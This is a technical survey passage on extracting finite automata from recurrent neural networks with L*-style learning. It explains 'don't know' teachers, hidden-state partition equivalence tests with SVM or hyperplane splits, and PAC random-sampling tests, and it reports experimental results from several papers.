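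Moeller, Wiener and colleagues (2023) adapted L* to work with incomplete tables. Their learner keeps a queue of these tables and uses a solver to fill in a table's blanks so that it yields an automaton. If this is impossible, the solver identifies a set of conflicting constraints. The learner uses them to choose new prefixes and adds one or more extended tables to the queue.

Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026) present an algorithm that uses no queue in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*. They store the answers in a tree and use the solver to look for a DFA with at most n states that fits them, starting at n = 1 and raising n whenever none exists. This guarantees a smallest possible automaton. The algorithm also scales better than that of Moeller and colleagues, whose program could handle only about half of the problems in a standard benchmark collection.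 The new program solved almost all of them within 200 seconds each.

Stan and colleagues use a single table and call the solver once per hypothesis. Their teacher can also supply rules of the form "if this word is in the language, so is that one", even when the status of both words is unknown. They designed this for proving that systems with any number of processes are safe, where the first word describes a state of the system and the second a state that can follow it. For a network, such a rule could express a belief about undefined words, for example that swapping one neutral letter for another never turns an accepted word into a rejected one.

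All of these learners give up something that L* guarantees. First, the smallest automaton that fits the teacher's answers may not be unique. Suppose the alphabet has the single letter 0, and the teacher accepts the empty word, rejects 0 and answers "don't know" for everything longer. One state isn't enough, since the two definite answers differ. With two states, the rejecting state can either loop back to itself on 0, so that the automaton accepts only the empty word, or return to the accepting state, so that the automaton accepts all words of even length. Both automata are as small as possible and fit every definite answer, but they classify 00 differently, and the solver determines which one the user sees.

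Learning can also take longer. Laumen and colleagues point out that deciding whether a k-state DFA fits the definite answers is NP-hard, even when the words to accept and the words to reject both form regular languages. L* with a complete teacher needs only polynomial time. Stan and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by not requiring the smallest automaton. Any solution is enough for a safety proof, but an automaton meant to explain a network may then have states that the network's behavior doesn't require.

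Even the smallest automaton has a weaker justification than one from ordinary L*. As in ordinary L*, two prefixes need different states if they have definite, opposite answers on some suffix. But Laumen and colleagues show that two prefixes with no such suffix can also be impossible to merge, because merging them would force other merges that contradict each other. The justification for a state may then depend on the solver's whole search, with no pair of words that a reader could check on the network.

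The finished DFA, like any DFA, still accepts or rejects the undefined words. The solver determines those results, so a reader who runs a@b.com@b.com through the automaton learns nothing about the network.

### Use on neural networks

No published study appears to use a "don't know" teacher to extract a DFA from a recurrent network. The closest work uses language models and differs in what it learns.

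Carrasco and colleagues restricted GPT-2 with a guide automaton, which specifies the symbols allowed at each point, and learned a probabilistic automaton for the combination. Strings that the guide excludes have probability zero and count as undefined. In one version of their method, the teacher marks these strings as undefined. In another, called Omit-Zero, the learner never queries them. On random automata of about 1,000 states, Omit-Zero was about 3 times as fast as the first version and 24 times as fast as a learner that did not treat these strings specially.

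They also had GPT-2 generate 10,000 decimal numbers digit by digit and compared them with 10,000 from the learned automaton. Statistical tests found no difference between the two sets. When they allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, the finer tests did find a difference. Their method keeps a unique smallest automaton because it puts excluded strings in a separate group, so the learner never has to guess a missing answer.

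Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues greatly improved their results by letting a language model answer "unsure" to membership queries. Their learner skips those words and asks about others. For comparison, they also ran plain L* with each "unsure" changed to "no", because they knew of no version of L* that could handle such answers, although Grinchtein, Leucker and Piterman had published one in 2006. The language model answers queries about a task described in its prompt, so "unsure" means the description doesn't determine the answer. Extraction instead learns the network's own behavior, so running the network always gives the answer.

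Using these learners on a recurrent acceptor therefore requires a rule for when to answer "don't know". One rule is to give that answer whenever the network's score falls within a band around the decision threshold. This is easy to implement and would deal with the rounding problem. It would not reliably catch unfamiliar words, because nothing in training pushes their scores toward the threshold, and the score for a@b.com@b.com can be as far from it as the score for a@b.com. An automaton that recognizes valid inputs would catch them, but writing one requires already knowing a good deal about the language.

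## Testing equivalence against a refined partition of hidden states

An equivalence test can run only a finite number of the infinitely many possible words. Weiss and colleagues use the network's hidden states to choose them. If two prefixes lead to exactly the same hidden state, adding the same continuation to each always produces the same classification, so a test that has explored the continuations of one prefix can skip those of the other. In practice, two prefixes almost never lead to exactly the same hidden state. The test therefore partitions the hidden states into regions and treats all states in a region as equivalent until the network's classifications show that they are not.

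### Exploring the regions alongside the hypothesis

Any partition defines an automaton, which Weiss and colleagues call the abstraction of the network. As in Omlin and Giles's method, each region is a state of the automaton, and a single hidden state from the region determines whether that state accepts and where its transitions lead. The hypothesis and the abstraction are both guesses about the network, so if they are not equivalent, at least one is wrong. The test builds the abstraction region by region, runs the hypothesis on the same words, and stops when it finds a difference between them.

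The test can notice a difference early because L* only proposes minimal automata. If the abstraction is equivalent to a minimal hypothesis, all words that lead to the same region must lead to the same hypothesis state. (Several regions may correspond to one hypothesis state, because the abstraction can contain redundant states.) So when a word first leads to a region, the test links that region to the hypothesis state the word leads to. Later words that lead to the region should lead to that hypothesis state too.

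The test keeps a queue of hidden states, each stored with the word that produced it. At the start, the queue holds only the network's initial hidden state, with the empty word, and the test links its region to the hypothesis's initial state. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the oldest hidden state h from the queue, with its word w. If the network's verdict on h differs from the hypothesis's verdict on w, this is a classification conflict, and the test returns w as a counterexample.
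2. If the test has already expanded a hidden state from the same region, go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, expand h. For each letter a, run the network one step from h to get the hidden state for wa, and follow the hypothesis to its state for wa.
4. If the new hidden state's region has no link yet, link it to that hypothesis state. If it already has a link to a different hypothesis state, this is a partitioning conflict, and the test has to resolve it before going on. If there is no conflict, add the new hidden state to the queue.

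If the queue runs empty, the test accepts the hypothesis.

Taking the oldest entry first makes the search breadth-first, so it reaches short words before long ones. The test also takes little computation because it expands only one hidden state per region. If it reaches k regions and the alphabet has m letters, it visits 1 + km hidden states before accepting.

### Resolving a partitioning conflict

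Suppose the words w₁ and w₂ lead the network to the same region but lead the hypothesis to different states, q₁ and q₂. Because the hypothesis is minimal, some suffix s separates q₁ from q₂, so the hypothesis accepts exactly one of w₁s and w₂s. The test finds a shortest such suffix with another breadth-first search, which starts from the pair (q₁, q₂), follows the same letters from both states, and stops at a pair in which only one state accepts.

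In the abstraction, w₁ and w₂ lead to the same state, so the abstraction gives w₁s and w₂s the same verdict. At least one of the two automata must therefore be wrong about the network. To find out which, the test runs the network on both words:

- If the network disagrees with the hypothesis on either word, that word is a counterexample, and the test returns it.
- If the network agrees with the hypothesis on both words, it accepts one and rejects the other. The hidden states after w₁ and w₂ then behave differently, and the test splits the region.

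Other words may have reached the region before w₂. The test tries the suffix s on all of them before splitting the region, because improving the hypothesis takes priority over refining the partition. If none of them gives a counterexample, one split separates the hidden state after w₂ from the earlier ones, and the exploration starts again with the new partition. The partition carries over from one equivalence query to the next, so the test doesn't have to repeat earlier splits.

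When the test has several candidate counterexamples, it checks them from shortest to longest and returns the first real one. In their 2018 experiments, Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples made the hypothesis much larger without making it generalize better.

### Why every counterexample is real

The test can return a word after a classification conflict or a partitioning conflict, and in both cases the network and the hypothesis classify that word differently. In a classification conflict, the test returns w, whose hidden state h it computed by running the network along w one letter at a time. The network's classification of h is therefore its classification of w, and it differs from the hypothesis's. After a partitioning conflict, the test runs the network on the whole word and returns the word only if the hypothesis classifies it differently. The partition affects which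 words the test compares but is never used to classify them.

The test splits a region only when it has found two words that lead there and a suffix that, when appended to both, makes the network accept one and reject the other. Any correct partition must therefore separate the hidden states that the two words reach.

Acceptance has no such guarantee. It shows that the hypothesis agrees with the abstraction, but the abstraction is a guess that relies on one expanded hidden state per region. If another hidden state in the region behaves differently, the test may miss the difference. As Weiss and colleagues point out, the hypothesis and the abstraction can then be equivalent to each other while both differ from the network.

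### A run on Tomita's fourth grammar

Suppose the partition for the earlier network, which accepts exactly the words without 000, starts with a single region. L* first proposes the one-state automaton that accepts everything. The test expands the hidden state for the empty word, which the network accepts. The hidden states for 0 and 1 fall in the only region, and the hypothesis stays in its only state, so there is no partitioning conflict. The network also accepts 0 and 1. The queue is now empty, so the test accepts the hypothesis, even though it is wrong about every word containing 000.

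This would happen with any network. L* starts with a one-state hypothesis only if the network classifies the empty word and every one-letter word the same way. With a single region, the test checks exactly those words, so it can't find a classification conflict, and a one-state hypothesis can't cause a partitioning conflict. The first equivalence query therefore can't reject the hypothesis unless the test also gets words from another source.

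Suppose L* does get 000 from elsewhere and builds the four-state hypothesis with states ε, 0, 00 and 000. The partition still has one region, which the test links to state ε. The test then expands the empty word and finds that 0 leads to the same region but to hypothesis state 0. The shortest suffix that separates states ε and 0 is 00, since the hypothesis accepts 00 and rejects 000. The network also accepts 00 and rejects 000, so the test keeps the hypothesis and splits the region.

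What happens next depends on where the other hidden states fall. Suppose they form four tight clusters, one for each hypothesis state, and each split leaves the clusters still to come on the same side as the newest word. Then there are three conflicts in all:

| Regions before the split | Colliding words | Separating suffix | Words to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε and 0 | 00 | 00 and 000 |
| 2 | 0 and 00 | 0 | 00 and 000 |
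| 3 | 00 and 000 | ε | 00 and 000 |

The same two words resolve every conflict, because the network accepts 00 and rejects 000. With four regions, the exploration finds no more conflicts. It visits 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 hidden states, for the words ε, 0, 1, 00, 01, 000, 001, 0000 and 0001, and accepts the hypothesis, this time correctly.

These nine words are the nine rows of L*'s final observation table, so L* had already queried all of them. The only new evidence is where their hidden states lie. For example, the hidden states for 1, 01 and 001 are in the same region as the empty word's, which suggests that the network treats all four prefixes alike.

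This evidence can mislead, as it does for the network that wrongly accepts 10001. The prefixes ε and 1 behave differently in that network, but if their hidden states share a region, the test never expands 1. It therefore never reaches 10001 and accepts the same four-state hypothesis. To find the mistake, the test would have to expand 1, 10, 100 and 1000, each before any other word in its region. A finer partition makes that more likely but slows the exploration.

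### Splitting with a support vector machine

A split must separate the new hidden state from the earlier ones without undoing any previous split. It should also generalize, because many other hidden states will fall in the region later, and if the boundary puts them on the wrong side, the test will need further splits.

Weiss and colleagues use a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places the boundary between two sets of points as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Theirs uses a radial basis function kernel, which lets the boundary curve. It assigns a hidden state x to one side or the other by the sign of

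Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

The xᵢ are the hidden states in the conflict, with yᵢ = +1 for the new one and yᵢ = −1 for the earlier ones. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b, and γ is one divided by the number of hidden values. The exponential is close to 1 when x is near xᵢ and falls toward 0 with distance, so hidden states near the new one tend to be classified with it.

A decision tree stores the partition. Each inner node holds one SVM, and each leaf is a region. To find the region of a hidden state, the program starts at the root and uses the output of the SVM at each node to choose the next branch until it reaches a leaf. A split replaces one leaf with an inner node and two new leaves, so it adds exactly one region, however many hidden values the network has.

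The SVM sometimes fails to separate the new hidden state from all the earlier ones. Weiss and colleagues discourage this by setting a high penalty for misplaced points, but they accept an imperfect split if it separates the new state from at least one earlier state. If the earlier states still grouped with the new one cause another conflict, the test splits again.

### Precautions against early acceptance

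Starting with one region and adding others one at a time keeps the partition small, but it also makes the test accept small hypotheses too easily. Weiss and colleagues take two precautions against this.

At every equivalence query, the test checks the two starter words from the worked example of L*, a short accepted word and a short rejected word. No one-state hypothesis can classify both correctly, so the test can no longer accept one. This matters most for a language like the email addresses, where the network rejects the empty word and all single characters. The first hypothesis therefore rejects everything, and L* needs a valid address as a counterexample to get past it. For balanced parentheses, the starter words are the empty word and a closing parenthesis, which L* asks about anyway.

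If no such words are available, the test can draw random words instead. In the experiments on the Tomita grammars and the random DFAs, it checked 100 random words of up to ten letters whenever it was about to accept a hypothesis. For Tomita's third, fourth and seventh grammars, the first counterexample came from these random words rather than the partition.

The other precaution is to make the first split much more aggressive. At the first partitioning conflict, the test compares the new hidden state with the mean of the earlier ones and picks the d dimensions on which they differ most. It then splits the whole space along each of those dimensions, at the midpoint between the new state's value and the mean, which produces 2ᵈ regions. Weiss and colleagues used d = 10, which gives 1,024 regions. The result resembles Omlin and Giles's boxes, but the test splits only the dimensions that matter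 for the conflict, and it places each split between values that the network produced.

Most of the partition seems to come from this first split. In experiments on 40 imperfectly trained networks, Weiss and colleagues report final partitions averaging 1,029 to 1,035 regions, so the SVMs added only about five to eleven. But the first split can't replace the starter words, because it happens only after a partitioning conflict, which a one-state hypothesis never causes.

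The two precautions together can still fail. In an appendix to the 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues describe 54 extractions from networks trained on random DFAs, all using starter words and d = 10. In 36 of them, the test accepted an automaton for exactly the target language. In one, it accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a five-state target. The automaton was a poor match, and average agreement for the three networks in that setting was only about 93% on words of length 10. Weiss and colleagues suggest increasing d if random sampling shows that the accepted automaton is too simple, so someone has to keep checking the automaton after the test accepts it.

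### Results on random automata

The main experiments come from the extended paper, which appeared online in 2022, and use the 180 networks trained on random DFAs.

Weiss and colleagues generated ten DFAs for each of three combinations of alphabet size and number of states. They trained three LSTMs and three GRUs on each DFA, with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500. The training sets had 5,000 words of up to 100 letters, with a label for every prefix, and the sampling favored words that avoid dead ends such as a permanently rejecting state. Each extraction had a 30-second limit, after which the program returned the latest hypothesis, but most finished sooner.

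The table shows averages over ten networks. Agreement is how often the extracted automaton matches the network on 1,000 random words of length 100. "No precautions" gives the agreement when Weiss and colleagues repeated the extractions using no random words and only one cut in the first split.

| Letters | Target states | Hidden size | LSTM: states | LSTM: agreement | LSTM: no precautions | GRU: states | GRU: agreement | GRU: no precautions |
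|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 50 | 10.8 | 100% | 63% | 5.0 | 100% | 63% |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | 5.0 | 100% | 63% | 5.0 | 100% | 66% |
| 3 | 5 | 500 | 5.0 | 100% | 63% | 5.0 | 100% | 66% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 19.9 | 99% | 74% | 11.8 | 100% | 74% |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 6.6 | 100% | 74% | 5.0 | 100% | 74% |
| 5 | 5 | 500 | 5.0 | 100% | 74% | 4.9 | 100% | 74% |
| 3 | 10 | 50 | 67.8 | 88% | 65% | 76.2 | 92% | 54% |
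| 3 | 10 | 100 | 23.4 | 99% | 57% | 23.3 | 100% | 54% |
| 3 | 10 | 500 | 10.0 | 100% | 54% | 10.0 | 100% | 59% |

With these precautions, the extracted automata match the well-trained networks almost perfectly. L* needed few counterexamples, between 1.8 and 5.6 on average, and none was longer than 20 letters. The low figures are for networks of hidden size 50 with ten-state targets. These networks had not learned their targets well, and their average test accuracies were 91% and 94%.

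Some averages are well above the target size. The LSTMs of hidden size 50 with a three-letter alphabet and five-state targets scored 100% on their test sets (to two decimal places), yet the extracted automata had 10.8 states on average. Every state is needed to match the network's own answers, so at least one of those networks had not learned its target language exactly. The average of 4.9 states for GRUs of hidden size 500 means that one automaton was too small for its target, although the average agreement still rounds to 100%.

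Without the precautions, the extractions took well under a second in all but one setting, because the test accepted the first hypothesis almost every time. The automata had about two states on average and agreed with the networks on 54% to 74% of words. Since an automaton with hardly any structure can reach 74%, an agreement of 88% is less impressive than it sounds.

The experiment removed both precautions at once, so it can't show how much each contributes. The random words may contribute a lot, since Weiss and colleagues found that random sampling alone was enough for many of these languages. The partition has a clearer advantage on languages like balanced parentheses, where random words are rarely well nested.

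The earlier comparison with fixed boxes and k-means clusters covered two of these settings. Across all the settings, fixed boxes gave automata with about 17,000 to 103,000 states on average, and the k-means automata agreed with the LSTMs on 65% to 98% of words of length 100.

Ten networks per setting is a small sample. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Kifer and colleagues trained 3,600 networks across ten random initializations. They reported significant instabilities in extraction with L*, although earlier research had described the method as robust.

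Weiss and colleagues tested whether the abstraction could be returned in place of the L* hypothesis, using the 40 imperfectly trained networks whose extractions ran out of time. For LSTMs of hidden size 50, the last hypothesis agreed with the network on about 90% of random words after 1,000 seconds, and the last abstraction on about 65%. They suspect that L* does better because it keeps a growing list of suffixes and checks its states against all of them, while a region records only an immediate accept-or-reject classification and the next transitions. The gap may also arise because the test always looks for a counterexample before it splits a region.

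### Regression for networks with numerical outputs

A partition is in effect a function from hidden states to states of the hypothesis. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) extends the test to networks that output a number instead of a verdict. The method extracts a weighted automaton, which has a vector of weights after each word instead of a single current state. It replaces the partition with a regression that predicts this vector from the network's hidden state, and it refits the regression when it contradicts the words explored so far.

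The search first tries words whose predicted vectors are far from those of all explored words, and it stops extending a word once more than M explored words have predicted vectors close to its own. When the training data left out certain patterns of letters, M = 2 gave more accurate automata than M = 5 or a plain breadth-first search. Okudono and colleagues suggest that a wider search picks up counterexamples from the excluded patterns, where the network's behavior is arbitrary. Without the regions, a single equivalence test may never end, because predicted vectors can stay scattered indefinitely. With a finite partition, each exploration runs out of regions to expand.

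### Splitting with a hyperplane

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026), in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, went back to DFAs and replaced the SVM with a formula. They had presented the work at a conference in October 2025. To separate two hidden states h₁ and h₂, they compute

z = h₂ − h₁, m = (h₁ + h₂)/2, b = −z · m

and split the region along the hyperplane z · x + b = 0. This hyperplane passes through the midpoint m at a right angle to the line from h₁ to h₂. Expanding the products shows what the split does:

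z · x + b = ½(‖x − h₁‖² − ‖x − h₂‖²)

The result is positive if x is closer to h₂ and negative if x is closer to h₁, and x is grouped with the nearer one. For example, if h₁ = (0.1, 0.3) and h₂ = (0.7, −0.1), then z = (0.6, −0.4), m = (0.4, 0.1) and b = −0.2. For x = (0.5, 0.4), the formula gives 0.30 − 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.06, so x is grouped with h₁.

The split needs no training and always separates h₁ from h₂. A linear SVM trained on just these two points would find the same boundary. The formula doesn't use the information in the region's other hidden states, which Weiss and colleagues' SVM takes into account. Wickramasinghe and colleagues use some of that information when a region contains both accepted and rejected hidden states, by splitting between the hidden state that doesn't fit and the mean of the others.

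Their search is also different. Instead of expanding one hidden state per region, the program goes through all words, shorter ones first, up to the maximum length in the training data. For each word it compares the verdicts of the hypothesis, the partition and the network. This can take a long time, so they added rules for stopping. The program accepts the current hypothesis in any of these cases:

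- It has reached words more than five letters longer than the last counterexample without finding another.
- It has made more than ten splits without finding a counterexample.
- Ten seconds have passed.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues argue that the first two rules did no harm, because further counterexamples were unlikely by then. That is plausible for the languages they studied, but the rules would miss a network that makes its first mistake on a much longer word.

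### Results of the hyperplane method

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested the method on 27 languages: the seven Tomita grammars and 20 others over two or three letters, such as "contains 101" or "starts with 0 and ends with 1". For each language they trained one LSTM and one GRU with 16 hidden units. The networks are much smaller than those of Weiss and colleagues, and the words are much shorter, with at most 15 letters for binary alphabets and 10 for three-letter alphabets. The test set can therefore include every word up to the maximum length, so the measured agreement covers all of them.

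The extracted automaton agreed with the network on 100% of these words for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs, and on at least 90% for the other four GRUs.

Some networks had learned the wrong language, and their extracted automata agreed with them on 100% of words. For Tomita's fifth grammar, the words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, both networks classified only 83% of words correctly, and only half of the words they accepted were in the language. A network that accepts every word of even length would get exactly these scores, but that rule needs only two states and the extracted automata had four, so the networks' rule must be slightly different.

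To compare the two kinds of split, Wickramasinghe and colleagues put SVMs into their own program and left everything else unchanged. They compared the total time and the time until the last split or counterexample with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on paired measurements without assuming a normal distribution. Splitting with hyperplanes was significantly faster on both measures, with p = 0.004 for the LSTMs and p = 0.046 and 0.042 for the GRUs.

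The total times are hard to interpret, because 18 of the 27 LSTM extractions with hyperplanes and 22 of those with SVMs reached the ten-second limit. For the language of words that start with 1, the LSTM extraction took 0.63 seconds with hyperplanes and ten seconds with SVMs, but the last split or counterexample came after 0.15 seconds with hyperplanes and 0.19 with SVMs. Hyperplanes were not always faster by this second measure either. For words with 0 as their third letter, the last split or counterexample came after 5.85 seconds with hyperplanes and 0.44 with SVMs.

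The comparison also doesn't measure the speed of Weiss and colleagues' complete method, which searches differently and gets most of its regions from the aggressive first split. Since the program already runs the network on every word, it could find counterexamples by comparing the network with the hypothesis directly, without a partition. Wickramasinghe and colleagues did not run that version, so their results can't show how much the partition contributes.

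They tried starting from two to five k-means clusters instead of a single region. This reduced the number of splits, but computing the clusters took as much time as having fewer splits saved, and they found no significant difference in total time (p = 0.97).

The two LSTM failures, RL13 and RL19, both ran out of time while the program was still making changes. RL13 is the language of words whose fifth letter from the end is 1. The LSTM classified 99% of words correctly, but the extracted automaton agreed with it on only 68%. The language needs 32 states, one for each possible pattern of the last five letters. After ten seconds the hypothesis had 28 states and the partition had 17 regions, far too few to represent the target language.

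RL19 contains the words with at least three 0s followed by an even number of 1s. At most 49 of the 65,534 binary words of 1 to 15 letters belong to this language. The LSTM had learned it badly and accepted about 7% of all words. The extracted automaton agreed with the LSTM on 94% of words, but an automaton that rejected everything would have agreed on about 93%. Judging by the precision and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) in the paper, the extracted automaton accepted only about a tenth of the words that the LSTM accepted.

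## Testing equivalence by random sampling

Random sampling needs only the network's outputs, not the hidden states that the partition test needs, so it works on any program that accepts or rejects words. At each equivalence query, the test draws words independently from a fixed probability distribution and runs both the network and the hypothesis on each one. It returns the first word on which they disagree, or accepts the hypothesis if they agree on the whole sample.

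Angluin suggested random sampling in 1987 as a substitute for equivalence queries when no teacher can answer them exactly. The method belongs to probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, in which a learner may make small errors and occasionally fail altogether. In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (2018), Mayr and Yovine used this method to extract automata from neural networks.

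### How many words to draw

The user chooses two limits. The first, ε, is the highest tolerable probability that the network and the hypothesis classify a randomly drawn word differently. The second, δ, is the highest tolerable probability that the run accepts a hypothesis for which that probability exceeds ε.

Suppose a hypothesis has a disagreement above ε. A single random word fails to expose it with probability below 1 − ε, and n independent words all fail with probability below

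(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

For a single query, sampling (1/ε) ln(1/δ) words would reduce this risk to δ. With ε = δ = 0.05, that is 60 words. But L* proposes a series of hypotheses, and each bad one could be wrongly accepted. If ten bad hypotheses each had a 5% chance of being accepted, the run would accept one of them 40% of the time.

Angluin's remedy is to allow the i-th query a risk of only δ/2ⁱ. Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ/2ⁱ and solving for n gives

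n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

rounded up to a whole number. The risks then add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ, however many queries the run takes. Each query needs newly drawn words, because the current hypothesis depends on the earlier samples and the calculation assumes words that are independent of it.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 74 words at the first query and 199 at the tenth. Each query needs about 14 more words than the one before, and all ten together need at most 1,366.

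Reducing ε increases the sample size far more than reducing δ does. In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) extracted automata from an LSTM trained on a form of balanced parentheses with one neutral letter. Dividing ε by 100 raised the average sample at the last query from 1,899 words to 203,007. Dividing δ by 100 as well raised it only to 295,111. The average extraction time rose only from 3 seconds at the loosest setting to 12 at the strictest.

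The sample can be this small because the test accepts only if it finds no disagreement. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to check a network against a specification by sampling. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an observed rate is far from the true one. With both parameters at 0.05, the paper's formula requires 738 words, ten times as many as the first query above.

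### What acceptance guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ over all the random draws in a run, an accepted hypothesis disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of words drawn from the sampling distribution. In many repeated runs with ε = δ = 0.05, no more than about one in twenty would accept a hypothesis that disagrees with the network on more than 5% of such words.

The guarantee holds for whatever distribution the user picks, but only for that distribution. It does not rule out errors on a particular word or group of words with a total probability below ε. One example is the network that is correct on Tomita's fourth grammar except that it accepts 10001. For the Tomita grammars, Weiss and colleagues drew random words by choosing a length from 0 to 10 uniformly, then choosing each letter uniformly. A draw produces 10001 with probability 1/11 × 1/32, or about 0.3%. If L* proposes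 the correct four-state DFA for the grammar at its second query, the test draws 88 words and finds 10001 about 22% of the time. Otherwise it accepts the DFA, and the guarantee still holds because 0.3% is well below the ε of 5%.

### Balanced parentheses under uniform sampling

An automaton can disagree with a network on only a small fraction of words and still miss most of what the network has learned. Suppose a network correctly classifies balanced parentheses over an alphabet of 28 symbols, the two parentheses and 26 others. Of the 28⁶ (about 482 million) words of length 6, only 10,143 are balanced with a nesting depth of exactly two, so a test that samples these words uniformly draws such a word about once in 47,500 tries.

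- Such a word may consist of (()) and two letters. There are 15 ways to place the letters and 26² ways to choose them, which makes 10,140 words.
- Without letters, the only possibilities are (()()), (())() and(()).

The total is 10,143 words, or about 2 in 100,000, so a random sample of 1,000 contains one only about 2% of the time. A test on words of this length will therefore usually accept a hypothesis that handles single parentheses correctly and rejects all deeper nesting.

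An even cruder hypothesis, which accepts exactly the words that contain no parentheses, satisfies the guarantee at ε = 0.05. About 64% of words of length 6 contain none, and nearly all the others are unbalanced, so the hypothesis disagrees with the network on only 1.4% of words.

Longer words are more likely to reach depth two because they have more room for parentheses. Words of depth exactly two make up 0.02% of all words of length 10, so 1,000 draws have about a 20% chance of finding one. At length 20, they make up 0.25%, and the chance rises to about 92%. The sampler that Weiss and colleagues used for this language draws up to 1,000 words of each length, starting from length 1. It eventually gets past depth one, but far more slowly than their partition test. Words of depth exactly three are much harder to find. At length 20, they are about as rare as words of depth two are at length 6.

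Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, also reports that L* with a sampling test learned regular languages accurately but did poorly on context-free ones, a class that includes balanced parentheses and palindromes. Zuurmond attributes this to the approximate equivalence queries, although no DFA could have matched these target languages exactly.

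### Limiting the size of the run

If the network's language is not regular, the test may keep finding disagreements forever. Mayr and Yovine therefore added limits to L* and called the result Bounded-L*. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019), a thesis that extends their paper, describes two of these limits, one on the number of states in the hypothesis and one on the length of membership queries. If a hypothesis fails its test and has too many states, or if filling the observation table requires a word that is too long, the algorithm stops and returns its latest hypothesis.

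That hypothesis failed its last test, so the original guarantee does not apply to it. But the failed test still provides information if it runs the whole sample and counts the disagreements. Suppose it finds k disagreements in n words. If the true disagreement were above some value ε\*, the probability of finding exactly k would be below C(n, k) e^(−ε\*(n − k)), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. Mayr sets this equal to δ and solves for ε\*:

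ε\* = (ln C(n, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k)

With δ = 0.05, one disagreement in 199 words gives ε\* = 4.2%, and five give 12.7%.

This calculation concerns only the last test of one particular run. Mayr and colleagues later proved a bound that covers every way a run could end. For a given k, it takes the largest value of

(ε n(i) + ln C(n(i), k)) / (n(i) − k)

over all the queries i at which the run could have stopped. For ε = δ = 0.05, this raises the bound to 11% for one disagreement and 29% for five. Both formulas are very cautious, since five disagreements in 199 words is a rate of only 2.5%. Anyone who needs a sharper estimate can draw a new sample after the run and count the disagreements in it.

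Mayr tested Bounded-L* on five LSTMs, varying ε and δ for the first and setting both to 0.05 for the other four. Test error is the fraction of words in the target language's test set that the network misclassified.

| Target | Test error | Limits | Different DFAs extracted | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The empty word and words ending in a | 0% | never reached | 1 (100 runs) | 2 |
| A DFA from an earlier paper | 43% | 10 states | 6 (20 runs) | 11–13 |
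| The same DFA, with other training data | 33% | words of length 12 | 11 (20 runs) | 4–27 |
| Alternating bit protocol, a scheme for resending lost messages | 25% | words of length 5 | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Customer actions on a shopping site | 0.006% | 10 states, words of length 16 | 6 | 3–13 |

For the network with 43% test error, every run hit the state limit, yet the extracted automata disagreed with the network on less than 5% of newly drawn words, so a network can perform its task badly and still be easy to approximate with an automaton. For the network with 33% test error, every run hit the length limit, and all the automata disagreed with the network on more than 5% of newly drawn words. All the measured disagreements were consistent with ε\*.

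The variation between runs is more worrying. Repeated extractions from one network gave automata with 4 to 27 states, depending on which words the test drew. Mayr suggests that the network's language may not be regular and that the sampling and the choice of counterexample also contribute. A single extraction would not reveal this variation, so it is worth repeating the extraction before drawing many conclusions from the states.

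Requiring a smaller disagreement, ε, can also lead to a weaker guarantee. Mayr and colleagues tried to extract automata from an LSTM that classified the action sequences of a cruise controller with 99.91% accuracy, allowing 200 seconds per run. With ε = 0.01, four of five runs finished, but their automata had exceeded the state limit, and the average bound on the disagreement was 7%. With ε = 0.001, three finished, again over the limit, and the average bound was 23%. With ε = 0.0001, none finished. A smaller ε requires a larger sample, which is more likely to contain disagreements, so L* keeps adding states until it reaches the state or time limit.

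### Choosing the distribution

There are infinitely many words, so no distribution can give them all the same probability. A test could draw uniformly from all words up to some maximum length, but with an alphabet of 28 symbols, about 96% of the draws would have exactly the maximum length. Samplers therefore usually choose the length separately. Khmelnitsky and colleagues stop with a fixed probability p before each letter, which gives every word some chance of appearing. The average length is 1/p − 1, or nine letters when p = 0.1.

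Drawing letters uniformly requires no knowledge of the task, and it produces strange words on which a network may behave unexpectedly. It works well for simple languages. Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven Tomita grammars by random sampling alone, with up to 1,000 words per query. But uniform sampling can miss almost all of the structure that matters, as it does with balanced parentheses. Khmelnitsky and colleagues warn that the distribution has to suit both the network and the property being checked.

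Drawing from the training distribution would solve this particular problem. About 60% of the words that Weiss and colleagues used to train their balanced-parentheses networks were balanced, including deeply nested ones. Some of the unbalanced words were made from balanced ones by adding, removing, changing or moving up to nine characters. Sampling from this distribution would probably produce a counterexample to a depth-one hypothesis within a few draws, and ε would measure disagreement on words like those the network was trained to handle.

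The network is also most reliable on these words, so the test is less likely to find one that the network misclassifies. If the test reuses the training set and the network fits that set perfectly, the test can never return a misclassified word. The training data may also be unavailable, which is one reason Mayr gives for querying the network instead of learning an automaton directly from the data.

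If the network is a language model, the test can instead generate words by sampling symbols one at a time from the model's next-symbol probabilities until it draws the end marker. This produces words to which the model assigns high probability, including nested ones if it has learned nesting, but seldom words that it would reject.

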